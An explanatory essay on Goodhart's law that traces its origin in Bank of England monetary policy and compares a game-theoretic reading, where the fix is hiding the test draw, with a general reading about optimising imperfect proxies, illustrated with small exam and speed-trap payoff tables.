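# Goodhart's law: a general principle about measures, or advice not to announce your move in a game?

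## What does Goodhart's law say, and what is the dispute?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a number that has been a good guide tends to become a worse one when people start using it to control or judge. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England on monetary policy between 1968 and 1985. Most people know it in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Writers on schools, hospitals, policing and scientific publishing now cite it, usually to warn about rewarding people by numbers.

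They do not agree on why it holds. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Learned helplessness about "teaching to the test"*, gives the example of a school that teaches multiplication up to 10 × 10. An education department tests the school with the same two questions every time, 5 × 5 and 7 × 8. If the department judges schools on the results, many teachers will have their pupils memorise "25" and "56" and skip the other ninety-eight products, so the pupils will pass without knowing what 6 × 6 is.

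One diagnosis is that the department revealed its questions in advance. If it had drawn two new problems at random each year, teachers could not have known which to drill and would have had to teach the whole table to get good scores. That is roughly the post's remedy. Someone who knows a little game theory may add that the whole problem was that if you show the other player your move, they will exploit it.

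The other diagnosis is that getting two answers right was always different from knowing how to multiply. Correct answers and skill went together until the department gave people a reason to produce one without the other. Hiding the questions removes one way the two can differ but may leave others, since a child can recite the entire table and still not know when a problem calls for multiplication.

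The *goal* is what the person setting the measure cares about, which here is that children can multiply. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the goal, such as the share of right answers. A proxy becomes a *target* when someone bases rewards, penalties or choices on it, as the department does when it ranks schools by score. *Gaming* means raising the proxy in ways that do not serve the goal. Drilling two products is gaming even if the teacher means well.

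### The monetary case

Goodhart's own case involved no exam and, at the time he first described it, no published British target either. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, a memoir of his career, tells the story from inside the Bank. For most of the 1960s the British authorities had restrained spending partly by capping what banks could lend to the private sector. The caps had costs: *The 1981 Budget*, a study in economic history, describes how they froze lending at an arbitrary date and favoured established customers over newer businesses. Whether the Bank could manage without them turned on a statistical question: how predictable was the *demand for money*, the amount of money that households and firms choose to hold at given incomes and interest rates? In schematic form the relation is

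log M = a + b log Y − c r

where M is the stock of money, Y is national income at current prices, r is the interest rate, and a, b and c are numbers that an economist estimates from past data. If those numbers hold steady, fast growth in M tells the central bank something about Y, and hence about inflation, and the bank can slow M by raising r.

In 1970 the Bank published a study that Goodhart had worked on. The relation looked quite stable for both M1, a narrow count of money, and £M3, a broad count that includes interest-bearing bank deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge because its staff could trace changes in it to the lending behind them. It also used the finding as one argument for the 1971 reform that abolished the caps. If the demand for money was stable and responded to interest rates, interest rates would be enough to keep money under control.

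The £M3 relation failed within a couple of years of being estimated. In 1972 and 1973, bank lending and broad money grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain. Goodhart attributes much of this to the reform itself. Banks were now free to compete, and they offered such attractive interest on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking a loan and depositing it straight back. Such a loan raises M without raising Y. Critics had a simpler explanation, that monetary policy had been too loose. Unlike £M3, M1 continued to behave as the equation predicted.

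Goodhart was intrigued that something similar had happened abroad. Estimates of the demand for money went wrong in most developed countries in those years, and the worst failure was almost always in the measure of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In a first-person note that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he grants that some deterioration was to be expected, given the oil shock and the property boom and bust, but finds it remarkable that the chosen measures deteriorated most. He also mentions that each country had tended to choose the measure with the most stable record up to that date. The best of several track records owes something to luck, so part of the later deterioration would follow from the selection alone.

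British governments adopted published monetary targets only in 1976, during a sterling crisis. The Conservative government elected in 1979 then made a target for £M3 central to its strategy, despite warnings from the Bank that the relation was too unreliable for this. By then there was also a limit on the growth of interest-bearing deposits, which insiders called the corset, and banks had learned to route business around it. When the authorities removed the limit in the summer of 1980, that business returned to the banks' books. £M3 rose by nearly 5% in one month, more than double what the Bank's staff had forecast, and kept growing fast in the following years. Inflation nevertheless fell at almost exactly the rate the government had wanted, which Goodhart attributes to high interest rates, a high exchange rate and the government's confrontation with the unions.

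The government missed its target badly but still achieved much of what the target was for. This fits poorly with the usual account of Goodhart's law, in which the measure improves but what it is meant to track does not.

### From "regularity" to "measure"

Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* recounts that Goodhart made his remark in 1975, in a paper called "Problems of Monetary Management" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney. He proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." He has since called it a humorous, throwaway line based on limited empirical observation, with no deeper analysis. The 1997 memoir describes it as a jocular footnote and gives a slightly different version, in which a government does the controlling and the regularity "will collapse" rather than "will tend to collapse".

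The law then spread beyond economics. Keith Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, a chapter on accounting and management, rendered it as the law "that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". He treated it as an inescapable consequence of modern accountability. A year later the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an article on audit in British universities, credited Hoskin and shortened the law to the version most people now quote. They generally attribute her sentence to Goodhart. The Cambridge mathematician Michael McIntyre (2000), who also traced the law from Goodhart through Hoskin to Strathern, generalised it further. He compared it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle on the ground that measuring a system usually disturbs it, a claim that no longer mentions targets.

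Strathern's own example was an exam result. She wrote that the more people come to expect an upper second-class degree, the less well it discriminates between individuals. This doesn't depend on students seeing the questions in advance. If nearly everyone gets the same class of degree, whether through honest work, generous marking or cramming, it can no longer be used to distinguish between them.

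The shortened version loses a lot by replacing a regularity, which is a relation between two quantities, with a measure, which is only one. In 1973 £M3 was still a good count of notes, coins and deposits, but the Bank cared about it only because of its link to incomes, and that link had failed. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, notes that the law concerns genuine regularities, which depend heavily on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Britain's lending caps were one such institution, and the Bank used data from the years of the caps to argue for removing them.

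In *goodhart as epistemologist*, the economics writer Dan Davies argues from the law's original wording that Goodhart did not object to targets in general, and could hardly have done so in his job. A thermostat both measures and targets a room's temperature without making it a bad measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a very good measure of progress against smallpox. On Davies's reading, the law applies to intermediate quantities, which people use as guides because they believe them to be connected to what they want. (Davies names the wrong measure of money, M0 instead of the £M3 in Goodhart's own account, but the error doesn't affect his argument.) He infers that "teaching to the test" is a misnomer for failing to test for the outcomes you want.

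That seems right about the 1975 sentence, but it is less clear which cases the escape route covers. A health ministry sees the number of *reported* infections, and if it punishes districts for reporting them, it may get fewer reports. Davies allows for this but classes it as gaming, which he regards as a wider and more complicated problem than Goodhart's. Much of the present dispute arises because popular usage has merged the two.

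### Campbell and Lucas

Two related ideas date from the same decade. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. Campbell's law, as people now call this, describes a problem that grows by degrees, whereas Goodhart wrote of collapse. It also adds a second harm, because the department in the multiplication example ends up with both a useless score and worse teaching than it would have had without the test. Campbell had achievement tests in mind, among other things. He thought they could be valuable indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the scores became the goal of teaching.

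The Lucas critique is a theoretical argument by the American economist Robert Lucas. Economists estimate relations from data on people who were living under a particular policy and acting on their expectations about it, so the estimates depend on those expectations. If the policy changes, people will act differently once they realize it, and the estimated relations will change. The standard example is the old finding that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. A government might try to lower unemployment by keeping inflation permanently higher. But if the effect came from rising prices surprising firms and workers, it will fade as they learn to expect the rises and write them into wages and contracts.

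Goodhart says in his note that his law captures the core of Lucas's point but is rather more general, because the people who set a target also have an incentive to show success. When they notice someone manipulating the figures, they may ignore it. The forum post *The Importance of Goodhart’s Law* also treats Lucas's critique as the more specific of the two, but one commenter on the post thinks Goodhart's law is more specific.

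In Lucas's case, behaviour changes because people understand the policy, or come to understand it, and choose accordingly. That reason is what matters for the dispute about exams. It already looks like a game in which the government moves and the public works out the move and responds. The game is unusual in one way, since the workers bear the government no ill will and only want wages that keep up with prices. Secrecy would also do little to help the government, because if it inflates year after year, rising prices in the shops will reveal its policy.

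### Two readings

Game theory has the terms needed to state the first position exactly. In a *matrix game*, or normal-form game, each player picks one option without seeing the other's pick, and a table gives the payoffs. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin under a hand, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. A *best response* is the option that gives a player the highest payoff, given what that player expects the other to do; the matcher who expects heads should play heads. A *mixed strategy* is a random choice among options with fixed probabilities, such as tossing the coin before laying it down, which leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. *Commitment* means binding oneself publicly to a strategy before the other player chooses. A town does this when it installs speed cameras and posts the fine at the roadside because it wants drivers to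 know, but a player in matching pennies has good reason to keep the choice secret.

The **game-theoretic reading** is that Goodhart's law is advice not to reveal your move to a player who will exploit it. In its strongest form, the argument is that whoever sets a test chooses what to check, and whoever prepares for it chooses where to put effort. If the person preparing knows what will be checked and wants something different from the tester, their best response is to work only on what will be checked. The argument needs no premise about statistics, schools or central banks. It explains why a measure can work well for years and then fail when someone attaches rewards to it, since nobody had a reason to respond before. It also suggests a cure, keeping the choice secret, which is plausible for the multiplication test. On this view, the popular slogan describes a symptom of careless play without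 explaining its cause.

According to the **general reading**, the law describes what happens to any imperfect proxy when it is optimised, whether or not there is an opponent. LessWrong's reference page *Goodhart's Law* explains that a proxy can at best describe part of the goal, and whoever optimises for it also optimises for the parts of it that nobody wanted. *The Importance of Goodhart's Law* argues that superiors want something they cannot easily put into words, so they set a simple proxy that has so far correlated with it. Over time, their subordinates try every way of achieving the proxy. People and organisations that pursue only the proxy gain on those that also try to serve the goal, so a high score becomes weaker and weaker evidence that the goal has been met.

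The mechanism can work, though more slowly, even if no one exploits the measure. Competition favours whoever scores well, whether or not they understand why. A teacher who sincerely believes in drill will gain an advantage over colleagues if drill suits the test, even if the teacher never thinks about the test.

On the game-theoretic reading, a proxy that stays perfectly secret should remain as accurate as it was before rewards were attached to it, because nobody can aim at a measure they don't know. A commenter under *The Importance of Goodhart's Law* proposes that companies let only top management know the measure, give a prize to the first employee who guesses it, and then switch to another. A reply points out that without the prize, a manager would tell subordinates the measure in order to look good for running a high-performing group. In a separate exchange under the same post, about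 the scores LessWrong users earn from each other's votes, a commenter grants that people who know nothing about how they will be judged cannot really cheat, but adds that they may still guess that the measure will be simple. The example is the old joke about the Soviet nail factory, which makes tiny nails when the plan counts nails and giant ones when the plan weighs them. If the factory didn't know the measure, it could make one massive nail and a great many tiny ones to do well on either count or weight.

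If the general reading is right, secrecy would stop people from deliberately aiming at the measure, which may be the largest part of the damage, but some failure would remain. An employer who hires the top scorers on a secret test still hires some people who were lucky on the day and some who are good at tests. Secrecy also doesn't correct for anything the test leaves out.

Goodhart's own case does not fit the first forecast well. The banks that bid for deposits in 1972 wanted market share. None of them stood to gain from making £M3 a worse guide to national income, and they would presumably have bid just as hard if the Bank had kept its preference for £M3 secret. A defender of the game-theoretic reading can correctly answer that the banks were making a best response to a policy, the end of the lending caps. But the Bank could not have ended the caps in secret. If "revealing a move" covers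 every change of policy that people notice, the reading covers both Goodhart's case and Lucas's, but the advice to keep quiet no longer follows from it. The episode is limited evidence, though, because it was a single, turbulent period, and if the critics who blamed loose policy were right, we can learn less about measures from it than Goodhart supposed.

In an exam, either the rule or the draw can be secret. The *rule* is how the examiner will judge performance: the syllabus, the format and the marking scheme. The *draw* is the particular set of questions picked under that rule. Ordinary exams publish the rule and hide the draw. In the multiplication example, the draw had become predictable, and the game-theoretic reading is most convincing in such cases. But a commenter on the same post observes that scores reflect both knowledge of the subject and test-taking skill, and that we know this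 because teachers can raise scores by teaching test-taking. They can do this without seeing any questions in advance, because students can practise using the format alone. If the narrow form of the game-theoretic reading is correct, such practice should help little when the questions are well guarded and drawn from the whole syllabus. If the general reading is correct, scores on unseen questions can still rise faster than students' knowledge.

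## How does an exam become a matrix game?

The game-theoretic reading is strongest in matching pennies. In each cell of the table below, the matcher's payoff comes first and the opponent's second, in pennies.

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Matcher plays heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Matcher plays tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

If the matcher announces heads and means it, the opponent plays tails and wins a penny every round. If the matcher instead announces that they will toss the coin and lay it down as it falls, the opponent knows their entire strategy but can't exploit it. Heads and tails each win half the time, so neither choice gains the opponent anything on average, and the matcher would do no better by keeping the strategy secret.

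A biased coin is in between. If the matcher's coin lands heads with probability p, an opponent who plays tails gains an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 pennies per round, and one who plays heads gains 1 − 2p. An opponent who knows p will choose the larger, so the matcher loses an average of |2p − 1| pennies per round. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time costs the matcher a fifth of a penny per round, and one that always lands heads costs a whole penny.

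In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved a general version of this for *zero-sum* games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. His *minimax theorem* covers any such game with two players and finitely many options. If A is the table of payoffs to one player, x is that player's mixed strategy and y is the opponent's, then

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy)

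On the left, the player commits to a mixture, and the opponent sees it and makes the most damaging reply. On the right, the opponent commits and the player replies. Since the two sides are equal, a player who has found the best mixture loses nothing by revealing it first. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) quotes von Neumann's recollection that he saw nothing worth publishing on games until he had proved this equality.

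In a zero-sum game, revealing your pick can leave you worse off, but you can safely reveal an optimal mixture. Revealing a pick is sometimes harmless too, because some zero-sum games have a single option that is best against a well-informed opponent. "Never reveal your move" is therefore too broad a rule, even for zero-sum games.

The matcher does have to hide how the coin fell. Schelling adds in a footnote that the opponent must also have no access to the machinery of the choice, the records of it, or any preparations that follow from it. An examiner would therefore have to keep students from seeing the printed papers or learning the questions from the colleague who proofread them.

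A player who picks by feel instead of tossing a coin also risks being predictable. The encyclopedia article *Matching pennies* notes that someone good at psychology may be able to predict an opponent over many rounds and come out ahead, which is impossible against a player who uses the equilibrium mixture. Professional footballers seem to randomise well, since statistical studies of penalty kicks found that the choices of kickers and goalkeepers resemble this mixture. The psychologist Joachim Krueger asks whether untrained players can randomise, or even want to. A teacher who avoids last year's topic because it feels too obvious may only be replacing one predictable habit with another.

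### An exam with two topics

Suppose a course has two topics, A and B, and the exam has room for only one of them. A student passes if they have learned the topic that comes up. Passing adds 10 to the student's payoff, and the effort of learning each topic subtracts 3. The examiner cares only about learning, so her payoff is the number of topics the student has learned. The student's payoff comes first in each cell. The last column gives the average payoffs when the examiner tosses a fair coin to choose the topic.

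| Student learns | Exam on A | Exam on B | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A only** | 7, 1 | −3, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **B only** | −3, 1 | 7, 1 | 2, 1 |
| **Both** | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

If the examiner announces that the exam will be on A, the student gets 10 − 3 = 7 by learning only A and 10 − 6 = 4 by learning both topics, so the student skips B. Under a fair draw between A and B, a student who knows only A passes half the time, for an average of 5 − 3 = 2. Learning both guarantees a pass and gives 10 − 6 = 4, so the student learns both.

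The student is certain to pass in either case, so an examiner who looks only at the results can't tell the two cases apart. A pass means that the student knows the whole course under the fair draw, but only half of it after the announcement. To its credit, the game-theoretic reading needs only four rows and some subtraction to reproduce the pattern that people cite Goodhart's law for, in which a result stops indicating what it used to, although the exam is no harder or easier to pass.

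The draw does not have to be perfectly fair. Let q be the probability, as the student sees it, that B comes up. For a student who already intends to learn A, adding B subtracts 3 from the payoff but raises the chance of passing by q, which is worth 10q, so the student will add B if q is above 0.3. Likewise, a student who starts from B will add A if the chance of A is above 0.3. With any draw between 30:70 and 70:30, the student will therefore learn both topics.

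In matching pennies, any bias causes a loss that grows steadily with the bias. In the exam, a moderate bias does the examiner no harm, but if a topic's chance of being drawn falls below a threshold, the student skips it entirely. The threshold is the effort of learning a topic divided by the value of passing, so it rises as topics become harder to learn. If they are hard enough, even a fair draw won't get the student to learn them.

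### Predictable without an announcement

The student's decision depends on q, which is a belief, so an announcement by the examiner matters only through its effect on q. If an examiner has announced nothing but has set topic A five years running, students will put q close to zero and learn only A, just as if she had announced it. The education department in the multiplication example did not need to publish 5 × 5 and 7 × 8, because asking them repeatedly would have had the same effect.

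Keeping the exam topic secret can fail even if both players reason perfectly. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Matching pennies has no equilibrium in fixed picks, because the loser would always gain by switching. In the exam game, "the student learns A, the examiner sets A" is an equilibrium. The student would lose by changing, and the examiner would gain nothing by setting B, because the student has finished learning by the day of the exam and the examiner's payoff is 1 whichever topic she sets. She therefore has no incentive to be unpredictable. If answers on B take slightly longer to mark, she has a reason to set A every year, and a student who knows this can work out the topic without an announcement.

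In practice, students often learn an examiner's habits from old papers. Commenters on *Exams and Overfitting*, a LessWrong post about what exams are for, describe fraternities and sororities that collect past exams and share them among members. Suppose one student has seen one of these archives and rightly puts the chance of A at 90%. Learning only A earns this student 0.9 × 10 − 3 = 6 on average, against 4 for learning both topics. A classmate without the archive, who thinks the chances are even, learns both. The first student knows half as much but earns more on average, and both pass nine times out of ten. One commenter complains that students outside these groups lose out when the professor grades on a curve. Another replies that anyone willing to collect and organise all that material will do fine in the real world. That may be true, but it gives up on using the exam to measure what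 students know about the course.

An examiner can also announce a lot about an exam without becoming predictable. A calculus lecturer in the same discussion had one class taking the exam on a Monday and another on the Wednesday, and expected the Monday students to tell the others about the questions. The lecturer told both classes in advance that there would be problems on optimisation, implicit differentiation and graphing, so that the Wednesday students would gain little from what they heard. The lecturer explained that optimisation draws on so much of the course that naming it barely narrows down what to study. If that is right, the students learned something true about the exam that they could hardly exploit.

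The examiner loses when students can predict what she will leave out, however they learn it. An announcement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the damage.

### The rule and the draw

In the fair-draw exam, the *rule* is that a coin flip decides between topics A and B, and the *draw* is the topic selected. The examiner needs students to know the rule, because they will learn B only if they believe it might come up. A student convinced that B never comes up would learn only A, even though the coin is fair.

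Schelling points out that a player in a zero-sum game randomises to avoid being anticipated, but in a game that mixes conflict with common interest, a player often wants the other side to anticipate correctly. His example is limited war, in which a government may want the enemy to know what limits it is observing, while its air force still randomises its flights within those limits. An examiner does much the same by publishing the syllabus and keeping the question paper secret.

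A commenter on *Exams and Overfitting* describes a procedure for this. If a course has two equally important halves, the teacher writes fifty questions for each and draws five from each at random, perhaps with a fixed mix of easy and hard ones. Central questions can appear every year, while a single slot goes to an exotic question drawn from a hundred. When students ask whether something will be on the exam, the teacher can honestly reply that it will, with a certain probability.

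The exotic slot seems to be the weak part of this plan. In the exam table, each exotic question has a 1% chance of appearing, so preparing for one makes sense only if a right answer is worth more than a hundred times the effort. The commenter expects students who want full marks to learn the exotic material, but most would probably do better to give up the marks for that slot, unless studying one topic covers many of the hundred questions.

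Publishing the rule can also reveal part of the draw. Schelling describes a similar dilemma about threats. A country that stations troops in a disputed area proves that it will fight there, but it also shows the enemy where the troops are. An examiner can show students past papers with B on them to make them take B seriously, but students will also learn her habits from those papers.

The proposal under *The Importance of Goodhart's Law* that only top management should know the measure would hide the rule itself, and the exam table gives it little support. The examiner wants students to learn both topics A and B, so a student who prepares for every possible draw has done what she hoped for. Suppose instead that call-centre employees know their manager counts either calls answered or complaints, but not which. An employee who prepares for both proxies may still not have solved anyone's problem.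 Similarly, a nail factory that hedges by making one massive nail and a great many tiny ones still has no useful nails. A secret rule leads people to spread their effort over whatever they guess might count, which helps only as far as those guesses together make up the goal.

People also can't check whether their superior is applying a secret rule honestly. Another commenter on the same post imagines a police chief who knows what a safe neighbourhood is and wants to give a raise to the officer who does most for safety. The officers can't verify that he is rewarding safety rather than money from drug busts or a kickback. He may do better to announce that pay depends on hours worked and complaints lodged, which are cruder measures but ones the officers can check.

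This commenter gives three reasons why people use a proxy: the goal may be hard to put into words, hard to commit to, or too slow or expensive to measure. A hidden draw helps with the third. According to *Exams and Overfitting*, a few hours are too short for questions on everything, so the examiner tests a random sample of topics and accepts an estimate. Sampling doesn't help when nobody can put the goal into words, because there is no list of topics to draw from. It also doesn't solve the commitment problem, since a chief can still take kickbacks.

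Goodhart's 1975 sentence concerns the rule rather than the draw, because it is about how a measure relates to the thing wanted. His own case had no draw, since the Bank was not choosing each month from a sealed list of monetary measures. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, observes that central banks have more or less given up intermediate targets like £M3 and now target inflation itself. That remedy changes the rule and keeps it public, whereas the one in the multiplication example hides the draw without changing the rule.

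The popular slogan is loose enough to cover both a predictable draw and a rule that was a poor proxy to begin with, with some justification, since a draw that everyone can predict amounts to a narrower rule. If all the students expect A, an exam on "A or B" is in effect an exam on A, even if the syllabus lists both. The game-theoretic reading correctly identifies predictability as one way a proxy can diverge from its goal, and its cure is to make the draw unpredictable. This makes the exam as good as its rule allows, but it can't improve the rule itself.

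This limit doesn't appear in the exam table, which is based on the assumption that a student who can answer the question on A has learned A. A physics instructor in the discussion under *Exams and Overfitting* describes a case in which some students could answer a question without having learned what it was meant to test. The instructor taught future doctors and wanted them to understand half-lives, which matter for drug dosing. The instructor explained that a discharging capacitor follows the same mathematics as the fading concentration of some drugs, and promised that a question on this would be on the exam. The exam contained a capacitor question and then the same question reworded in terms of drugs. Most students got the capacitor question right, but fewer got the drug version right.

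This is one teacher's recollection, without numbers, and the announcement may have widened the gap. But both questions were on the same topic, so a coin toss between topics would not have exposed the gap. The instructor found it by asking about the same idea in an unfamiliar form, and choosing to do that is a decision about the rule. Another commenter in the thread complains that random sampling rewards students who memorise a little of everything over those who study a few topics in depth. The table cannot represent that difference, because it only shows whether a student has learned a topic.

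### Are teacher and student opponents?

In matching pennies, the two payoffs in every cell add up to zero. In the exam table the sums run from −2 to 8, so the exam is not a zero-sum game and the minimax theorem does not apply to it. The fair draw works in the exam because of the particular costs and rewards, and we can only learn that by checking the table. The student and examiner also agree about a lot. Both would rather the student learned two topics than none. They disagree about the second topic, which the examiner always wants the student to learn, but the student wants to learn only if it might come up.

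Matching pennies is a much better model for a teacher who values surprise for its own sake. Philosophers have long argued over a puzzle in which a teacher announces that there will be an exam next week, on a day when the students won't expect it. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, because by Thursday evening they would know. With Friday ruled out, the same argument rules out Thursday, and so on back to Monday. They conclude that no such exam is possible, so they are surprised when the teacher gives it on Tuesday. Sober (1998), in *To give a surprise exam, use game theory*, models the situation as matching pennies and concludes that the teacher should leave some chance of an exam on the last day.

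*The surprise exam paradox, rationality, and pragmatics* (Ferreira and Zamora-Bonilla, 2008) shortens the week to two days. The teacher likes an unexpected exam best and an expected one least, and the students have the opposite preferences. In one version, the teacher must hold the exam by the second day, and the game ends early if the students wrongly expect it on the first. An exam on the second day surprises nobody. On the first day, the only equilibrium has both sides randomising, so a surprise is possible but never certain. If the teacher values a false alarm as much as a surprise, each side chooses between its two first-day options with equal probability, and the exam is a surprise one time in four. No strategy could guarantee the surprise the teacher announced, but an announcement that the exam *might* be a surprise would have been true.

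This teacher wins only when the students lose, whereas the examiner in the two-topic game gains nothing from catching students out. She would be happiest if every student passed because they all knew everything. She keeps the exam unpredictable so that the second topic is worth learning.

How unpredictable the examiner needs to be depends on how far her interests differ from the student's. The table assumed that the student gets nothing from learning except the pass. Suppose instead that each topic is also worth w to the student later on, in a job or simply as knowledge. The student now gains by learning B as well as A if w + 10q is greater than 3. If w is 2, the student breaks even when the chance of B is 10%, so the examiner can set A almost 90% of the time without losing anything. If w is more than 3, the student will learn both topics even if the examiner announces A, so she doesn't need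 to be unpredictable.

The advice "do not reveal your move to a player who will exploit it" therefore depends mainly on whether the player will exploit it. A student who would learn B anyway does not exploit the news that the exam is on A. Some lecturers name a topic in advance because they want students to put more work into it. The advice is sound when the untested material is worth less to students than the effort of learning it. As a description of exams in general, it leaves out the interest that teacher and student share.

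*Exams and Overfitting* opens with a student whose interests almost completely match the teacher's. The post's author takes classes to learn and uses the exam to find out how much of the material has sunk in. Someone who studied only the announced topics would find out only that they had learned those, so the author would rather not know the topics in advance. This student wants the draw hidden as much as the examiner does. A commenter describes memorising what will be on the exam, passing and then forgetting it, because employers want a diploma and have little use for what the university taught. For that student w is close to zero, and the original table applies unchanged. Both kinds of student may be in the same class. If the question paper leaks, both will pass, but only the one who wants the diploma will have skipped half the course.

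## When does it pay to announce the measure?

In the two-topic exam, the student learned both topics under a fair draw because learning each one took only 3 off the payoff, while a pass added 10. Suppose the course is harder, or the student weaker, so that learning each topic takes off 6. In each cell, the student's payoff again comes first and the number of topics learned second.

| Student learns | Exam on A | Exam on B | Fair draw |
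|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **A only** | 4, 1 | −6, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **B only** | −6, 1 | 4, 1 | −1, 1 |
| **Both** | −2, 2 | −2, 2 | −2, 2 |

If the examiner announces A, the student learns A and comes out 4 ahead. If she tosses a coin, a student who learns one topic gives up 6 for an even chance of 10, losing 1 on average, and a student who learns both is sure to pass but loses 2, so the student does best to learn nothing and fail. With this student, the examiner gets half the course learned by announcing the topic and none of it by following the advice never to reveal her move.

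The better choice changes when c, the cost of learning a topic, passes 5. Under the fair draw, learning one topic is worth 5 − c on average and learning both is worth twice that, 10 − 2c, so the student learns both if c is below 5 and neither if it is above. After an announcement, learning A is worth 10 − c, so the student learns it whenever c is below 10. The fair draw therefore gets more topics learned when c is below 5 (two rather than one), and the announcement gets more learned when c is between 5 and 10 (one rather than none). Above 10, the student learns neither topic under either policy.

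A pass is worth 10 to this student and learning the whole course takes 12 in effort, so no method of choosing questions can make it worthwhile to learn everything. Even examining both topics and passing only those who know both would fail. The examiner can make a pass worth more than 12, make the topics easier to learn, or settle for part of the course, for example by announcing the topic.

The announcement does make the exam a worse measure. A student who passes after hearing that the exam is on A may know nothing about B. Under the coin toss, everyone with a cost of 6 fails and knows nothing, so the results are perfectly accurate. An examiner who only wanted an accurate measure would toss the coin, but this examiner wants students to learn. The popular slogan that a target "ceases to be a good measure" doesn't address whether the target was still worth setting.

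### Concentrating the incentive

The American economist Edward Lazear developed this point into a general argument about incentives in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006), which starts from a disagreement about high-stakes tests. Educators worry that teachers and students will ignore whatever is not on the test. Others answer that many students would gain even from learning only the tested material. In his analysis, each side is right about some students. Students who find learning difficult need concentrated incentives, so the school should announce exactly what the test requires. More able students do better under a vaguer standard.

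He reaches this result by considering drivers and speed traps. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the police can watch one mile of a ten-mile road and the fine for speeding is 100. If they hide the patrol car at random, speeding on any mile carries an expected fine of 10. A driver who gains 5 per mile by speeding will slow down along the whole road, while a driver in more of a hurry, who gains 30 per mile, will speed along all of it. If the police announce which mile they are watching, the hurried driver slows down there, since a certain fine of 100 outweighs a gain of 30, but the patient driver now speeds along the other nine.

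The police can do better still with the hurried driver by announcing that their car will be somewhere in the first three miles, without saying exactly where. The expected fine in the zone is then about 33 per mile, enough to slow this driver down for three miles instead of one. In a four-mile zone, the expected fine would fall to 25 per mile and the driver would speed through it all.

The same calculation applies to an exam. If an examiner publishes a shortlist of k topics and draws one of them, a student who learns j of the topics gets j × (10/k − c) on average, where c is the effort of learning one topic. This rises with j if c is less than 10/k and falls if c is more, so the student learns the whole shortlist or none of it. The examiner should publish the longest list for which 10/k still exceeds c, which is one topic if c is 6 and three topics if c is 3. Her options range from full disclosure,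 where she lists only the topic she will test, to full secrecy, where any topic in the course could be drawn.

Random police crackdowns, in which police step up surveillance for a while and then relax it, may work in a similar way. *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that they can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime, and discusses variations of the model for speeding, drug enforcement and screening for terrorists. A thin presence every day might deter nobody, while a heavy presence on some days deters people on those days. On the logic of the road example, the police gain from unpredictable timing only if people notice when a crackdown is under way.

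Most classes contain both kinds of student. Suppose each topic takes half the class 3 units of effort to learn and the other half 6. With a fair draw, the stronger students learn two topics each and the weaker ones learn none. If the examiner announces A, everyone learns one. Both approaches average one topic per student, so an examiner who only counts topics is indifferent. If more than half the class is strong, the draw produces more learning in total, but the weaker students still learn nothing.

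A school could offer two exams, one on an announced topic and one with a fair draw. Letting students choose isn't enough alone, because a strong student gets 7 from the announced exam and only 4 from preparing fully for the draw, so everyone would take the announced exam. But if a pass in the harder exam, with the draw, is worth P, the strong student prefers it when P − 6 is more than 7, and the weak student stays with the announced exam when P − 12 is less than 4. If P is between 13 and 16, the students sort themselves correctly and the school doesn't need to know who is who. However, the school doesn't control P, which depends on how much employers and universities value the harder pass.

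This case for announcing "exact requirements" rests on conditions that are easy to overlook in the table, including that the announced part is worth learning by itself. A student who hears that the exam will be on topic A still has to learn all of A, since any of it might come up. A pupil who hears that the questions will be 5 × 5 and 7 × 8 only has to memorise two numbers. Both announcements concentrate the incentive, but the second concentrates it on something nearly worthless.

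The calculation also treats topics as separate. If learning B makes A easier, a student who hears only about A may study some of B anyway, so the announcement does less harm. The examiner also has to know roughly how hard her students find the material. If she announces the topic to a class with costs of 3, she loses one topic per student, and if she hides it from a class with costs of 6, she loses the one topic she could have got them to learn. A school that always announces the requirements to its weaker students gives them a narrower course every year, and skipping material one year may make the next year's topics harder to learn. Neither table covers this effect, because each describes a single exam.

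### Committing to a strategy

So far, announcing the measure has helped because students learn where to direct their limited effort. It can also help by changing what they expect the examiner to do. Suppose an examiner can set a multiple-choice quiz, which is quick to mark, or an essay, which is slow. The student can cram, which suits the quiz, or study properly, which suits the essay. The examiner's payoff now comes first in each cell.

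| | Student crams | Student studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Examiner sets the quiz** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Examiner sets the essay** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The examiner gains 2 if the student studies and 1 if she avoids marking essays. If both choose without seeing the other's choice, the quiz is always better for her, since she gets 2 rather than 1 if the student crams and 4 rather than 3 if the student studies. The student can work this out without an announcement, so the student crams and the examiner gets 2.

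Now suppose she publicly commits to the essay before the student starts work. The student's best response is to study, and she gets 3. She gains by giving up the quiz, even though it was better for her in every column, because the student now responds to the essay.

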